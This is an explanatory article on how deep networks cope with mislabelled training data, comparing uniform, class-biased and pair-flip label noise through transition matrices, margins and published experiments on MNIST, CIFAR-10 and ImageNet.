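# How deep networks learn from massively mislabelled data, and when class-biased errors make them fail

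## What label noise is and how it is measured

Label noise means wrong labels in the data a machine-learning system learns from. In image classification, a photograph of a dog may be labelled "cat" because an annotator slipped, the picture was blurry, or a program took the label from the text around the image on a web page. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) cites reports that put the share of wrong labels in real datasets between 8% and 38.5%. *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (Cordeiro and Carneiro, 2020) lists expert mistakes, disagreement between experts, poor images and accidental clicks among the main sources.

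A classifier trained on mostly wrong labels is often still useful. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, added 100 randomly labelled examples to their training data for every correctly labelled one, and their best network still recognised over 90% of handwritten digits. Other kinds of label noise do serious damage at much lower rates. The damage depends largely on which wrong labels occur and which images have them.

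### How a classifier learns from labels

Training starts from a collection of images, each labelled with one class from a fixed list. A deep neural network is a function with many layers and a very large number of adjustable weights. It takes in the pixels of an image and produces one score per class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials, so the results are positive and add up to 1. The network predicts the class with the highest probability.

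The label affects training through the loss, a number that measures how badly the network's prediction fits the label. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the labelled class. Suppose the network gives a picture 0.7 for dog, 0.2 for cat and 0.1 for fish. The loss is −ln 0.7, about 0.36, if the label is "dog", and −ln 0.2, about 1.61, if it is "cat". Training uses gradient descent, which changes the weights by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. Each step uses the average loss over a batch of randomly chosen examples, 128 in many experiments on label noise, and training usually passes through the whole dataset many times.

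The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) derives the formula behind each step. The derivative of the loss with respect to a class's score is the network's probability for that class, minus 1 if it is the labelled class. In the example, the correct label "dog" therefore pushes the dog score up with a strength of 0.3, while the wrong label "cat" pushes the cat score up with a strength of 0.8 and the dog score down with a strength of 0.7. A single wrong label has a larger effect here than a single correct one, and nothing in the procedure marks it as wrong.

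But the pushes add up over many similar images, and they balance only when the network's probabilities match the label proportions. If pictures like this one are labelled "dog" 60% of the time, "cat" 35% and "fish" 5%, the average loss is lowest when the network outputs 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. Dog still has the highest probability, so the prediction is right even though the probabilities reproduce the labelling errors.

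Researchers measure accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, on a test set of images kept out of training. According to *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020), researchers in this field commonly take a well-labelled dataset and deliberately corrupt the training labels but not the test labels. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that, on average across ten datasets, at least 3.3% of test labels are already wrong. That rate is small compared with the noise added in the experiments, but it is a reason not to read much into accuracy differences of one or two percentage points.

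Three datasets come up repeatedly. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, in greyscale at 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, in colour at 32 by 32 pixels. Its ten classes, listed in Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, include airplane, frog and truck. ImageNet is far harder, with photographs in 1,000 classes. Simple models exceed 95% accuracy on MNIST when the labels are clean, so 90% is a less impressive score than it sounds.

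### The transition matrix

The standard description of label noise is the transition matrix, *T*. It is a table with one row for each true class and one column for each label, and the entry *T*ᵢⱼ is the probability that an image of true class *i* carries the label *j*. Every row adds up to 1. The diagonal holds the probabilities of a correct label. Here are three such matrices for the classes dog, cat and fish, all with the same noise rate (ε, the share of labels that are wrong) of 40%:

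| Noise | True class | Labelled "dog" | Labelled "cat" | Labelled "fish" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | dog | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| | cat | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| | fish | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Class-biased | dog | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| | cat | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| | fish | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Pair-flip | dog | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| | cat | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| | fish | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 |

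Uniform noise, which many papers call symmetric, makes every wrong label equally likely. With *c* classes and a noise rate of ε, each wrong label has probability ε/(*c* − 1). Class-biased noise (also called asymmetric or class-dependent) favours some wrong labels over others, as when annotators mistake dogs for cats more often than for fish. Researchers usually build it from plausible confusions. Cordeiro and Carneiro report a common recipe for CIFAR-10 that relabels some trucks as automobiles, some birds as airplanes and some deer as horses. Pair-flip noise is the extreme case, where all the errors for a class go to one other class. In *Co-teaching*, a paper on a training method for noisy data, Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) relabel some examples of each class as the next class in the list, and some examples of the last class as the first.

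The three matrices differ in their margin, the probability of the correct label minus that of the most common wrong one. For dogs, the margin is 40 points under uniform noise, 25 under the class-biased noise and 20 under pair flips. If the noise rate rises to 55% and the proportions among the errors stay the same, dogs under uniform noise get the correct label 45% of the time and each wrong label 27.5% of the time, so the correct label is still the most common. Under pair flips, "cat" becomes more common than "dog", at 55% to 45%. "Cat" also leads under the class-biased noise, by about 3 points.

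In general, with *c* classes and a noise rate of ε, the margin is 1 − *c*ε/(*c* − 1) for uniform noise and 1 − 2ε for pair flips. In *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) use "tipping point" for the noise rate at which the correct label loses its lead. For uniform noise it is 90% with ten classes and 99.9% with ImageNet's thousand, but for pair flips it is 50% however many classes there are. In a five-class example from Han and colleagues, 45% pair-flip noise leaves a margin of 10 points, while 50% uniform noise leaves 37.5 points even though it produces more wrong labels.

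Papers count noise differently. Some draw the replacement label from all the classes, including the correct one, so a "corrupted" example can keep its correct label by chance. Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018) use this method in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN* and point out this effect. With ten classes, corrupting half the labels this way makes only 45% of all labels wrong.

The phrase "diagonally dominant" has a similar problem. Most papers use it to mean that each diagonal entry is the largest in its row, which is the same as a positive margin for every class. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) requires each diagonal entry to be the largest in its column. A matrix can meet the row condition and fail the column condition. Suppose dogs are labelled "dog" 40% of the time and each of the other two labels 30%, while cats are labelled "cat" 55% of the time and "dog"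 45%. Both diagonal entries are the largest in their rows, but the label "dog" is more common on cats than on dogs. The row condition matters for a classifier's accuracy because the classifier has to pick a label for a given image.

### When the image itself matters

With a transition matrix, the probability of each wrong label depends only on an image's true class, not on the image itself. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, call this an approximation of real corruption. They defend it for cases like dog breeds, where two classes may look so similar that a non-expert can't tell them apart in any picture.

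In other cases, label noise is image-dependent, meaning that the errors are concentrated on particular images. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, produce this noise by degrading images and having a pool of classifiers relabel them. For example, a dog can look like a cat when contrast loss leaves only its silhouette, and a handwritten 4 can look like a 9 when speckle closes the gap at its top. Describing this noise requires a separate matrix *T*(*x*) for every image *x*.

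An average over a class can hide a group of images that are always mislabelled. Drory and colleagues give the example of an annotator who labels every poodle as a cat. If poodles are a tenth of all dogs and the annotator makes no other mistakes, the dog row of the matrix is 0.9 "dog" and 0.1 "cat", a margin of 80 percentage points. Randomly mislabelling a tenth of the dogs as cats would give the same row, but in this example poodles never get the correct label. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) therefore makes the stronger assumption that the correct label is the most probable one for every image, not just for every class.

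Web data also contains open-set noise, images that belong to none of the dataset's classes, such as a photograph of a truck in a collection of digits. The matrix cannot represent these images because none of its rows corresponds to their true class.

### Replacement and dilution

One way to add noise to a clean dataset is replacement, which overwrites some of the existing labels. The dataset stays the same size, so each new error leaves one fewer correctly labelled example. At a noise rate of 90%, a set of 60,000 images has 6,000 correct labels left.

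Dilution keeps every correctly labelled example and adds randomly labelled ones. The dilution ratio α is the number of randomly labelled examples for each correctly labelled one. Rolnick and colleagues chose this method because most earlier studies had used replacement, which reduces both the proportion of correct labels and their absolute number. With replacement, a drop in accuracy could come from either change.

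The random labels in a diluted set are not all wrong, since a label drawn at random from *c* classes is right once in *c* times. A label in the combined set comes from the clean part with probability 1/(1 + α) and from the random part with probability α/(1 + α). The probabilities follow:

- correct label: 1/(1 + α) + α/(*c*(1 + α))
- each wrong label: α/(*c*(1 + α))
- margin: 1/(1 + α)
- noise rate: ε = α(*c* − 1)/(*c*(1 + α))

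With ten classes and α = 100, the correct label has probability 11/101, or about 10.9%. Each of the nine wrong labels has 10/101, about 9.9%. The margin is 1/101, just under one percentage point, and the noise rate is 90/101, or 89.1%, barely below the 90% at which the labels would carry no information at all. (Rolnick and colleagues use the letter ε for 1/(1 + α), the margin, and not for the noise rate.) For ten classes the conversion looks like this:

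| Dilution ratio α | Correct label | Each wrong label | Margin, in points | Noise rate ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% | 5.0% | 50.0 | 45.0% |
| 10 | 18.2% | 9.1% | 9.1 | 81.8% |
| 20 | 14.3% | 9.5% | 4.8 | 85.7% |
| 100 | 10.9% | 9.9% | 1.0 | 89.1% |

The noise rate ε hardly changes across the last three rows while the margin shrinks by a factor of nine, so ε is a poor guide at this end of the scale. It is also misleading when comparing datasets with different numbers of classes. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and α = 5, the noise rate is 83%, about the same as with ten classes and α = 10. But the correct label is about 200 times as common as any particular wrong label in the ImageNet case, and only twice as common in the ten-class case.

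Two datasets with the same ε can also contain different amounts of correctly labelled data. Replacing labels in the MNIST training set until the noise rate reached 89.1% would leave about 6,500 correct labels. Diluting the set to the same rate keeps all 60,000 correct labels and adds 6 million random ones, of which about 600,000 are correct by chance.

Rolnick and colleagues produced the 6 million examples by reusing images. At α = 100, each image appears 101 times, on average 11 times with its correct label and 10 times with each wrong one. This could make the task easier than it looks, because the repeats of an image favour its correct label on average. Under replacement, each image has only one label, which a large network can memorise. To test whether the repeats mattered, they diluted 2,500 correctly labelled digits with other MNIST images instead, and accuracy was essentially the same.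 MNIST has only 60,000 training images, so this check cannot go beyond 23 random labels per correct one.

### Majority and plurality

For the correct label to be the most probable one, it needs only a plurality of the labels, not a majority. *LiLAW* (2025), which proposes a method for weighting training examples, notes that even when more than half the labels in a class are wrong, the correct one can be the most likely if the errors spread over many classes. The diluted digits at α = 100 are an extreme case, with 89% of the labels wrong and the correct label ahead by one percentage point.

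If most images in a class are labelled correctly, the correct label is the most common one in that class. But a dataset can have mostly correct labels without this being true of every class. For example, a dataset might have ten classes of equal size, with nine perfectly labelled and 60% of the images in the tenth carrying the label of one other class. Only 6% of all the labels would be wrong, but in the tenth class the wrong label would be more common than the correct one.

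If a network matched the label proportions for each image exactly, it would classify every image correctly as long as the correct label was the most probable one, by any margin. Real networks learn from a finite sample of labels, and they can memorise the wrong ones. Han and colleagues trained a standard network on MNIST with 45% pair-flip noise, where the correct label leads by 10 percentage points, and its test accuracy was about 57% after 200 passes through the data. Rolnick and colleagues trained a network with a lead of one point, and its accuracy passed 90%. The correct label was the most probable one in both experiments, so the question is when that is enough for good accuracy and what else is needed when it is not.

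## Experiments with uniformly random wrong labels

Uniform noise is the simplest kind to study because it is described by a single number, either the noise rate ε or the dilution ratio α. An experimenter can raise that number step by step while holding everything else fixed, and knows exactly which labels are wrong. Real annotators don't make mistakes this evenly, so the results may not fully apply to real data.

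### The dilution experiments

In the first version of their paper, from May 2017, Rolnick and colleagues diluted MNIST up to α = 100 and CIFAR-10 up to α = 10. By the February 2018 revision, they had added ImageNet, up to α = 5.

The researchers trained the networks with the usual cross-entropy loss and no mechanism for detecting or discounting wrong labels. They used a batch size of 128 and the AdaDelta optimiser, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight to that weight's recent gradients. At each noise level, they trained separate networks with learning rates from 0.01 to 1 and kept the one that performed best.

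These are the results for the best network at the highest dilution on each dataset:

| Dataset | α | Correct label | Each wrong label | Margin, in points | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 10.9% | 9.9% | 1.0 | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 18.2% | 9.1% | 9.1 | about 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 16.8% | 0.08% | 16.7 | about 70% (top-5) |

Top-5 accuracy, a common measure on ImageNet, counts a prediction as correct if the true class is among the five highest-scoring classes. It is more lenient than ordinary accuracy, but random guessing would still score only 0.5%.

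The noise did reduce accuracy. Convolutional networks trained on clean labels usually misread about 1% of MNIST digits, so 91% accuracy means roughly nine times as many mistakes. Rolnick and colleagues note that clean labels always produce better results than the same quantity of noisy ones.

The harder datasets also got much milder noise. Only MNIST's handwritten digits had a margin between correct and wrong labels as small as one percentage point. On ImageNet, each wrong label was so rare that a network with even a rough estimate of the label proportions would get most images right. Rolnick and colleagues conclude that learning is robust to "an essentially arbitrary amount of label noise", provided there are enough clean labels. This extrapolates from α = 100 on an easy dataset and much lower ratios on harder ones. They did not go far beyond 100 on MNIST because the number of clean labels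 needed rises with the noise, and might have exceeded the 60,000 available.

### Which networks held up best

On MNIST, the simplest network tested was a perceptron, which computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the pixels. Its accuracy fell quickly as the noise increased, to about 40% at α = 100, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy fell more slowly for multilayer perceptrons, which put one, two or four layers of intermediate units between the pixels and the scores. The 91% accuracy came from a ConvNet with four convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image.

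The pattern was similar on CIFAR-10. As the share of wrong labels grew, a 101-layer ResNet, which has shortcut connections that carry signals past some layers, lost accuracy more slowly than ConvNets with four and six convolutional layers.

The smallest network did worst, even though small networks are less able to memorise wrong labels. A perceptron for MNIST has only 7,850 parameters, and at α = 100 it trained on 6 million examples, so it could have memorised only a tiny fraction of them. Something else must explain its poor accuracy, possibly the random variation in the training steps, which depends on the batch size and the learning rate.

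The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of an architecture's size from the effect of its design. A ConvNet has a built-in assumption that a stroke means much the same thing wherever it appears in the picture, while a multilayer perceptron has to learn this from the labels. Having less to learn from the labels should be a considerable advantage when they are nearly random. The results are consistent with Rolnick and colleagues' claim that larger architectures tend to be more robust, but they are equally consistent with better-suited architectures being more robust.

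### Where the noisy images come from

In these experiments the noisy examples were images from the dataset's own classes. Web collections also contain pictures of other things, so Rolnick and colleagues tried diluting CIFAR-10 from three sources and trained a six-layer ConvNet on each mixture:

- CIFAR-10 images with random labels, as before.
- Images from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 different classes, each with a random CIFAR-10 label.
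- White noise, meaning random pixels with the same mean and variance as the pixels of CIFAR-10, again with random labels.

The CIFAR-100 images cost about half as much accuracy as the mislabelled CIFAR-10 images, at every noise level. White noise cost nothing at all.

This is probably because a classifier depends on how labels are distributed for a particular kind of image, not over the whole dataset. When α = 10 and the noisy examples come from CIFAR-10, only 18% of dog pictures are labelled "dog". If the noisy examples are white noise instead, every dog picture still has the correct label. The random labels all belong to static, which looks nothing like a photograph, so what the network learns from them has no bearing on the test. CIFAR-100 images fall in between because they share some shapes and textures with CIFAR-10 images.

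Two datasets with the same proportion of random labels can therefore differ a lot in difficulty. Rolnick and colleagues expect natural datasets to lie between their CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 results, and they describe mislabelled images from the dataset's own classes as "in some sense a worst case". That holds for the three image sources they compared, all with uniformly random labels, but labels that favour a particular wrong class could still be worse. They also suggest that irrelevant images could help if their labels reflected a real similarity, such as a bus labelled "truck". They could not test this because their experiment assigned the labels at random.

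### Could the network simply count votes?

At α = 100, each MNIST digit has 101 labels, one of them guaranteed correct. A sceptic could object that a network able to count the labels for each image would recover the correct one by choosing the most common, which would make the 89% noise rate misleading.

But counting votes for each image separately doesn't work well. When 101 labels fall at random over ten classes, the most common class gets about 15 of them on average. The guaranteed correct label is one of the 101, so the chance that it belongs to the winning class is about 15 in 101. The vote would therefore give the correct label for only about 15% of the digits, slightly better than the 10.9% for a single label picked at random. For CIFAR-10 at α = 10, with 11 labels per image, the same calculation gives about 27%. To reach 91% on the digits or 85% on CIFAR-10, a network has to combine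 the labels of different images that look alike.

Repeating each image with different labels might protect the network from memorising individual errors. A large network can memorise a single label per image, but it cannot fit 101 conflicting ones. It does best on the training data by outputting the label proportions for that image, which are close to even.

Rolnick and colleagues ran a check with 2,500 correctly labelled MNIST digits that bears on both possibilities. They used new images as the noisy examples, instead of repeats of the same images. Each image then had exactly one label, so there was no majority label to pick out and no conflict between labels to hinder memorisation, yet accuracy was essentially the same as with repeats.

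This is good evidence that vote counting does not explain the result on MNIST, at least up to α = 23, where the supply of new images runs out. Extending the check to α = 100 would leave only 594 correctly labelled digits, too few for a network to learn well at that noise level. No equivalent check exists for CIFAR-10, where memorising wrong labels is a more serious problem.

The answer on memorisation is also less complete, because it depends on how long training lasts. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* reports that, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a single noisy label per image, accuracy peaked early and then collapsed as training continued, even with a loss function that used the exact transition matrix. In the MNIST check, new images were no worse than repeats under the training that Rolnick and colleagues used, but the two might not remain equal through much longer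 training.

### The effect of choosing the best learning rate

Reporting only the best result from several learning rates slightly overstates accuracy. Even if five learning rates were equally good, one would score highest by chance. With 10,000 test images and an accuracy near 91%, the sampling error of one measurement is about 0.3 percentage points, and picking the best of five would add about a third of a point on average. Random differences between training runs could add more, but they are unlikely to explain the gap between 91% and random guessing.

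A more practical concern is that choosing the learning rate relies on correctly labelled images, which somebody whose labels are 89% wrong may not have. They could compare networks on held-out noisy labels instead, but at α = 100 a ten-point difference in true accuracy shrinks to a tenth of a point, and detecting it would take a very large number of noisy labels. The choice matters because a learning rate that works well on clean data can fail on noisy data. The accuracies reported by Rolnick and colleagues are therefore best read as what a well-tuned network can reach, and the tuning may require a small set of trustworthy labels.

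Some evidence suggests that the details of training matter. A blog post from June 2024 describes a partial reproduction of the MNIST experiment of Rolnick and colleagues, using the same five kinds of network at α = 0, 25 and 50. The blogger found no published code and had to guess the layer sizes and the rule for when to stop training. As in the original experiment, accuracy fell with noise and larger networks tended to do better. But at α = 50, most of the networks scored below 60%, compared with the high 80s in the original, and the ConvNet was already below 90%.

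Those lower numbers deserve little weight, because the blogger ran each configuration only once and the code has errors. It carries a network's weights over from one run to the next, and its test for saving the best version of a network is reversed. The carried-over weights would more likely help than hurt, since the noisy runs began with networks that had already trained on clean labels. Still, this attempt can't establish whether the original accuracies are hard to reach or the reproduction just trained its networks badly. It does show that the paper leaves out details needed to repeat the experiment.

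### Replacing labels instead of adding them

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, replaced labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 at 14 noise rates between 0 and 100%, spreading the errors evenly over the nine wrong classes. They trained fairly small convolutional networks with two convolutional layers for MNIST and six for CIFAR-10, followed by fully connected layers.

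On both datasets, accuracy fell very slowly until the noise rate was close to 90%, the tipping point for ten classes. The paper also contains a proof that a suitable network with unlimited data can do as well as possible at any noise rate below this point. Above it, the correct label is the rarest one. At a noise rate of 95%, for example, the correct label has a probability of 5%, against 10.6% for each wrong label, so a network that learned these proportions perfectly would get almost every image wrong.

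These curves address a weakness of the dilution experiments, which never reduce the number of correct labels. At 80% noise, 12,000 of MNIST's 60,000 labels are correct, and at 85%, 9,000 are. Each image also has only one label, so the correct one can't be found by a majority vote among several labels for the same image.

The test was easier in another respect. The highest noise rate that Priebe and colleagues tried below the tipping point was 85%, where the correct label leads by 5.6 points, the same margin as dilution at α = 17. Their next rate was 90%, which leaves no margin, so they took no measurements in the range where Rolnick and colleagues got their most surprising result.

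Training was also very short, with three passes through the data for the MNIST networks and ten for the CIFAR-10 networks. Priebe and colleagues present their results as robustness without any special method for dealing with noise. But stopping early is itself a well-known way to limit the damage, and they list it as one in their discussion of earlier work. A network trained on each image only three times has little chance to memorise its label. The slow decline in accuracy is therefore evidence about what networks learn early in training, and it is compatible with the later collapse in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*.

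### Modern networks and the role of pretraining

More recent work uses vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how strongly each patch should influence the others. Mots'oehli, Mogale and Baek (2025), in *Balancing Accuracy, Calibration, and Efficiency in Active Learning with Vision Transformers*, compared four standard vision transformers (ViT) and three Swin transformers, a variant that processes patches within shifting windows. They used uniform noise on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, at rates from 0 to 90%. Here are the test accuracies for three of the networks:

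| Network | Dataset | No noise | 50% noise | 80% noise | 90% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, large, 32-pixel patches | CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 91.8% | 84.1% | 72.8% |
| ViT, large, 16-pixel patches | CIFAR-10 | 94.2% | 90.7% | 81.3% | 67.0% |
| Swin, base | CIFAR-10 | 90.1% | 87.9% | 82.3% | 73.4% |
| ViT, large, 32-pixel patches | CIFAR-100 | 76.5% | 70.1% | 60.1% | 49.5% |
| Swin, base | CIFAR-100 | 65.9% | 61.5% | 53.5% | 44.6% |

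Up to 80% noise, accuracy on CIFAR-10 declined slowly, much as in the older results. Larger networks usually did better, but at 90% noise on CIFAR-10 the large ViT with 16-pixel patches scored below the smaller ViT with the same patch size, which reached 68.9%. Mots'oehli and colleagues describe the Swin transformers as less robust. Yet between 0 and 90% noise on CIFAR-10, the base Swin network lost only 17 points, while the best ViT lost 22. The Swin network started from a lower accuracy, so the ranking depends on whether robustness means a high score under noise or a small drop.

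In the 90% column, these networks were right about 70% of the time on CIFAR-10, even though labels with 90% uniform noise carry no information when there are ten classes.

The way the noise was counted may be part of the answer. If some replacement labels were correct by chance, fewer than 90% of the labels were wrong. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives the share of wrong labels as *p* − *p*/*K* when a share *p* is relabelled at random among *K* classes. With 10 classes, a nominal 90% would mean that 81% of labels were wrong and that the correct label was 10 percentage points more common than each wrong one.

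The networks also had two other sources of information. Mots'oehli and colleagues were studying active learning, in which a program selects the images to label in successive rounds, and they started every run with 1,024 correctly labelled images. All the networks had been trained on ImageNet before they were trained on any of the noisy data.

Pretraining of this kind changes the task considerably. *An Embedding is Worth a Thousand Noisy Labels* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and colleagues, 2024) starts from DINOv2, a network trained on 142 million unlabelled images. It turns each image into a list of 1,024 numbers, and similar images get similar lists. With the original CIFAR-10 labels, a weighted vote among the nearest training images classified 99.4% of the test images correctly, without further training of the network.

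A pretrained network may already separate dogs from trucks and need the labels only to name the groups. That takes far less information than learning to tell them apart. In a group of 5,000 dog pictures, 80% uniform noise leaves about 1,000 labelled "dog" and about 440 labelled as each of the other classes, so the group's name is easy to identify from the most common label.

The transformer results are useful to anyone fine-tuning a pretrained network on noisy labels, now a common way to build a classifier. They are much weaker evidence about how much a network can learn from the noisy dataset itself, which is the question Rolnick and colleagues asked. A modern replication would have to train transformers from scratch on diluted data, with no clean starting set.

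*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports a related test outside image classification. A language model trained on about 1,200 mathematics problems and received a reward when its final answer matched the label. Training still gave good results with 60% of the labels wrong, but with 90% wrong the model did worse than one trained on a single correctly labelled problem. These results are only loosely comparable to those for image labels. If the model hardly ever produces the wrong answer given as the label, it receives no reward for that problem, whereas a wrong image label pushes a classifier towards the wrong class every time.

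### Why uniform noise is a favourable case

For any given noise rate, uniform noise gives the correct label the largest possible lead over the most common wrong label. The wrong labels have a total probability of ε across *c* − 1 classes. If the errors are spread evenly, each wrong label has a probability of ε/(*c* − 1). If they are spread unevenly, the most common wrong label has a higher probability than that, which reduces the lead.

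The correct label's lead over the most common wrong label can depend heavily on how the errors are distributed. Suppose there are ten classes and 60% of the labels are wrong. Under uniform noise, the correct label has a 40% share and each wrong label has 6.7%, a margin of 33 points. If half of the errors go to one class, that class has 30% and the margin drops to 10 points. If more than two thirds go there, the wrong label becomes the most common one. An experiment with 60% uniform noise would not reveal this problem, because ten-class accuracy barely drops at that rate.

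Uniform noise is also unrelated to what an image looks like. If one picture of a dog is wrongly labelled "cat", a nearly identical picture is no more likely to be labelled "cat" than "frog". The wrong labels on similar images are therefore spread across the classes, and only the correct label comes up more often than the rest. Human labellers often make the same mistake on similar pictures, and adding more pictures then repeats the mistake.

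## Experiments with labels biased towards particular wrong classes

People who mislabel a handwritten 4 are more likely to call it a 9 than a 0. The results of experiments on such bias seem to conflict. In some, the bias hardly affects networks until the favoured wrong label is almost as common as the correct one. In others, accuracy falls to around 50% while the correct label is still more common by 10 or 20 percentage points.

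### Tilting the noise step by step

Rolnick and colleagues tested class-biased noise on MNIST, using their four-layer ConvNet and 20 noisy labels for every correct one (α = 20). They kept the amount of noise fixed and used a bias parameter, δ, to vary only its distribution over the wrong classes. The noise is uniform at δ = 0, and at δ = 1 the most common wrong label is exactly as common as the correct one.

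They describe δ as how much more likely than chance the second most likely class is. The two endpoints show that it is a fraction and not a probability: it measures how far the leading wrong label has climbed from the uniform level towards the correct label. If the correct label keeps its share of 14.3% as δ rises, the margin is 4.8 × (1 − δ) points. The other wrong labels scale linearly, so some become more common and others rarer. Assuming equal steps between them, the shares are:

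| δ | Correct label | Most common wrong label | Least common wrong label | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.3% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 14.3% | 11.9% | 7.1% | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 14.3% | 13.8% | 5.2% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 14.3% | 14.3% | 4.8% | 0 |

The experiment also varied which wrong classes got the larger shares. To find out which digits a network confuses, the researchers repeatedly trained one on a small part of MNIST and recorded its mistakes on a test set. They then ranked the wrong labels for each digit from most to least confusable, in the reverse order, or at random.

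For all three rankings, accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until δ was nearly 1. Rolnick and colleagues conclude that the correct label needs to outnumber the most common wrong label by only "a small margin", but they don't say how small. A fall at δ = 1 is unavoidable, because a network that learned the label proportions perfectly would still have to guess between two equally common labels.

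The random ranking did slightly more harm than the bias towards confusable classes. Rolnick and colleagues suggest that this might help explain why networks often do well on real noisy data, where errors tend to favour related classes. The difference is weak evidence for that explanation, because if similarity between classes protected the network, the reverse ranking should have done the most harm, but they single out the random one.

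This test is severe because the margin gets very small, but mild because the errors remain spread over all nine wrong classes. Even at δ = 1, only about a sixth of the errors go to the favoured class, compared with a ninth under uniform noise. A real annotator who confuses 4 with 9 might put nearly all the errors in one class.

### Sending every error to one class

Pair-flip noise changes a fraction of the labels in each class to one particular wrong class. Drory and colleagues tested it with convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The networks resisted the noise until the rate approached 50%, whereas under uniform noise accuracy dropped noticeably only near 90%. Above 50%, the wrong label is more common than the correct one within each class, and the networks learned the wrong label instead.

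The networks' outputs fit this account. With 40% pair flips on CIFAR-10, the average output put most of its probability on the correct class and the class its labels were flipped to, roughly in proportion to each class's share of the labels. Drory and colleagues compared a network to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the *K* training images most similar to a new image and predicts their most common label. They derived a formula for this classifier's accuracy, and the networks' accuracy curves followed it fairly well.

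The comparison helps to explain why accuracy can fall before the noise rate reaches 50%. Suppose 45% of labels are flipped and all the neighbours of a test image belong to its true class. If *K* is 1, the prediction is right 55% of the time. With 25 neighbours, the correct label wins the vote about 69% of the time, with 101 about 84%, and with 1,001 almost always. A classifier that pools only a few labels will therefore often be wrong, even though the correct label has a 10-point lead.

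Priebe and colleagues found a similar limit when they flipped labels from each class to the next one in the list, again on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They report that their networks could tolerate these pair flips up to the theoretical limit of 50%. The noise rates they tried closest to that limit were 45% and 55%, so their curves don't show exactly where the collapse began.

### Varying the number of wrong classes

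Between pair flips and uniform noise there are cases where the errors go to a few classes. Oyen and colleagues sent them to one, two or five wrong classes. They started with artificial data, points in a plane belonging to as many as ten classes, with 100 training points per class and a small network with two hidden layers. The noise rate at which accuracy collapsed depended on how many wrong classes received the errors, and not on how many classes there were in total. With one wrong class it was 50%. (If the errors are split evenly, the correct label loses its lead at 67% with two wrong classes and at 83% with five.)

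They repeated the test on CIFAR-10, choosing wrong classes whose images looked similar to those of the true class. There they only used methods designed to handle label noise. Two of these were CleanLab, which removes examples it identifies as mislabelled, and MixUp, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. Sorting the results by margin gives this table:

| Noise rate | Wrong classes | Margin, in points | CleanLab accuracy | MixUp accuracy |
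|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5 | 52 | 86.7% | 85.0% |
| 40% | 2 | 40 | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| 60% | 5 | 28 | 81.7% | 76.0% |
| 40% | 1 | 20 | 83.4% | 77.8% |
| 60% | 2 | 10 | 73.1% | 64.3% |
| 80% | 5 | 4 | 50.7% | 28.2% |
| 60% | 1 | −20 | 21.7% | 12.3% |
| 80% | 2 | −20 | 8.0% | 4.6% |

The margin predicts these accuracies much better than the noise rate does. At a noise rate of 60%, CleanLab's accuracy ranges from 22% to 82%, depending on how many wrong classes the errors are spread across. Noise of 60% across five wrong classes lowers accuracy about as much as 40% noise with one.

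The row with a 4-point margin is harder to reconcile with the MNIST experiment of Rolnick and colleagues, in which a margin of this size or smaller did little harm. The correct label was still the most common one, yet CleanLab reached only 51%, MixUp 28%, and two other methods 16% and 22%. However, CIFAR-10 is a harder dataset than MNIST, and Oyen and colleagues replaced labels instead of adding them, which left only about 10,000 correct ones at 80% noise. It is also unclear how much the special methods helped or hurt, because there was no ordinary network for comparison.

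### Noise confined to some of the classes

The noise rate can also differ between classes. In *How Does Heterogeneous Label Noise Impact Generalization in Neural Nets?*, Khanal and Kanan (2021) corrupted nine of the ten classes in MNIST and CIFAR-10 and left the tenth clean. Each label in the nine classes had a given probability of being replaced by another label chosen at random. They tried eight probabilities from 0 to 100%, with each class in turn as the clean one. They trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on MNIST and an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10.

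Accuracy on the corrupted classes did not fall much until about 80% of their labels were wrong on MNIST, and about 60% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on the clean class stayed almost constant throughout.

On CIFAR-10, the decline started well before the tipping point of about 90%, while the correct label still led each wrong one by more than 30 percentage points. Khanal and Kanan observed that the ResNet could fit the wrong labels late in training, while LeNet-5 did not. This may partly explain the earlier decline, although the datasets also differ in difficulty.

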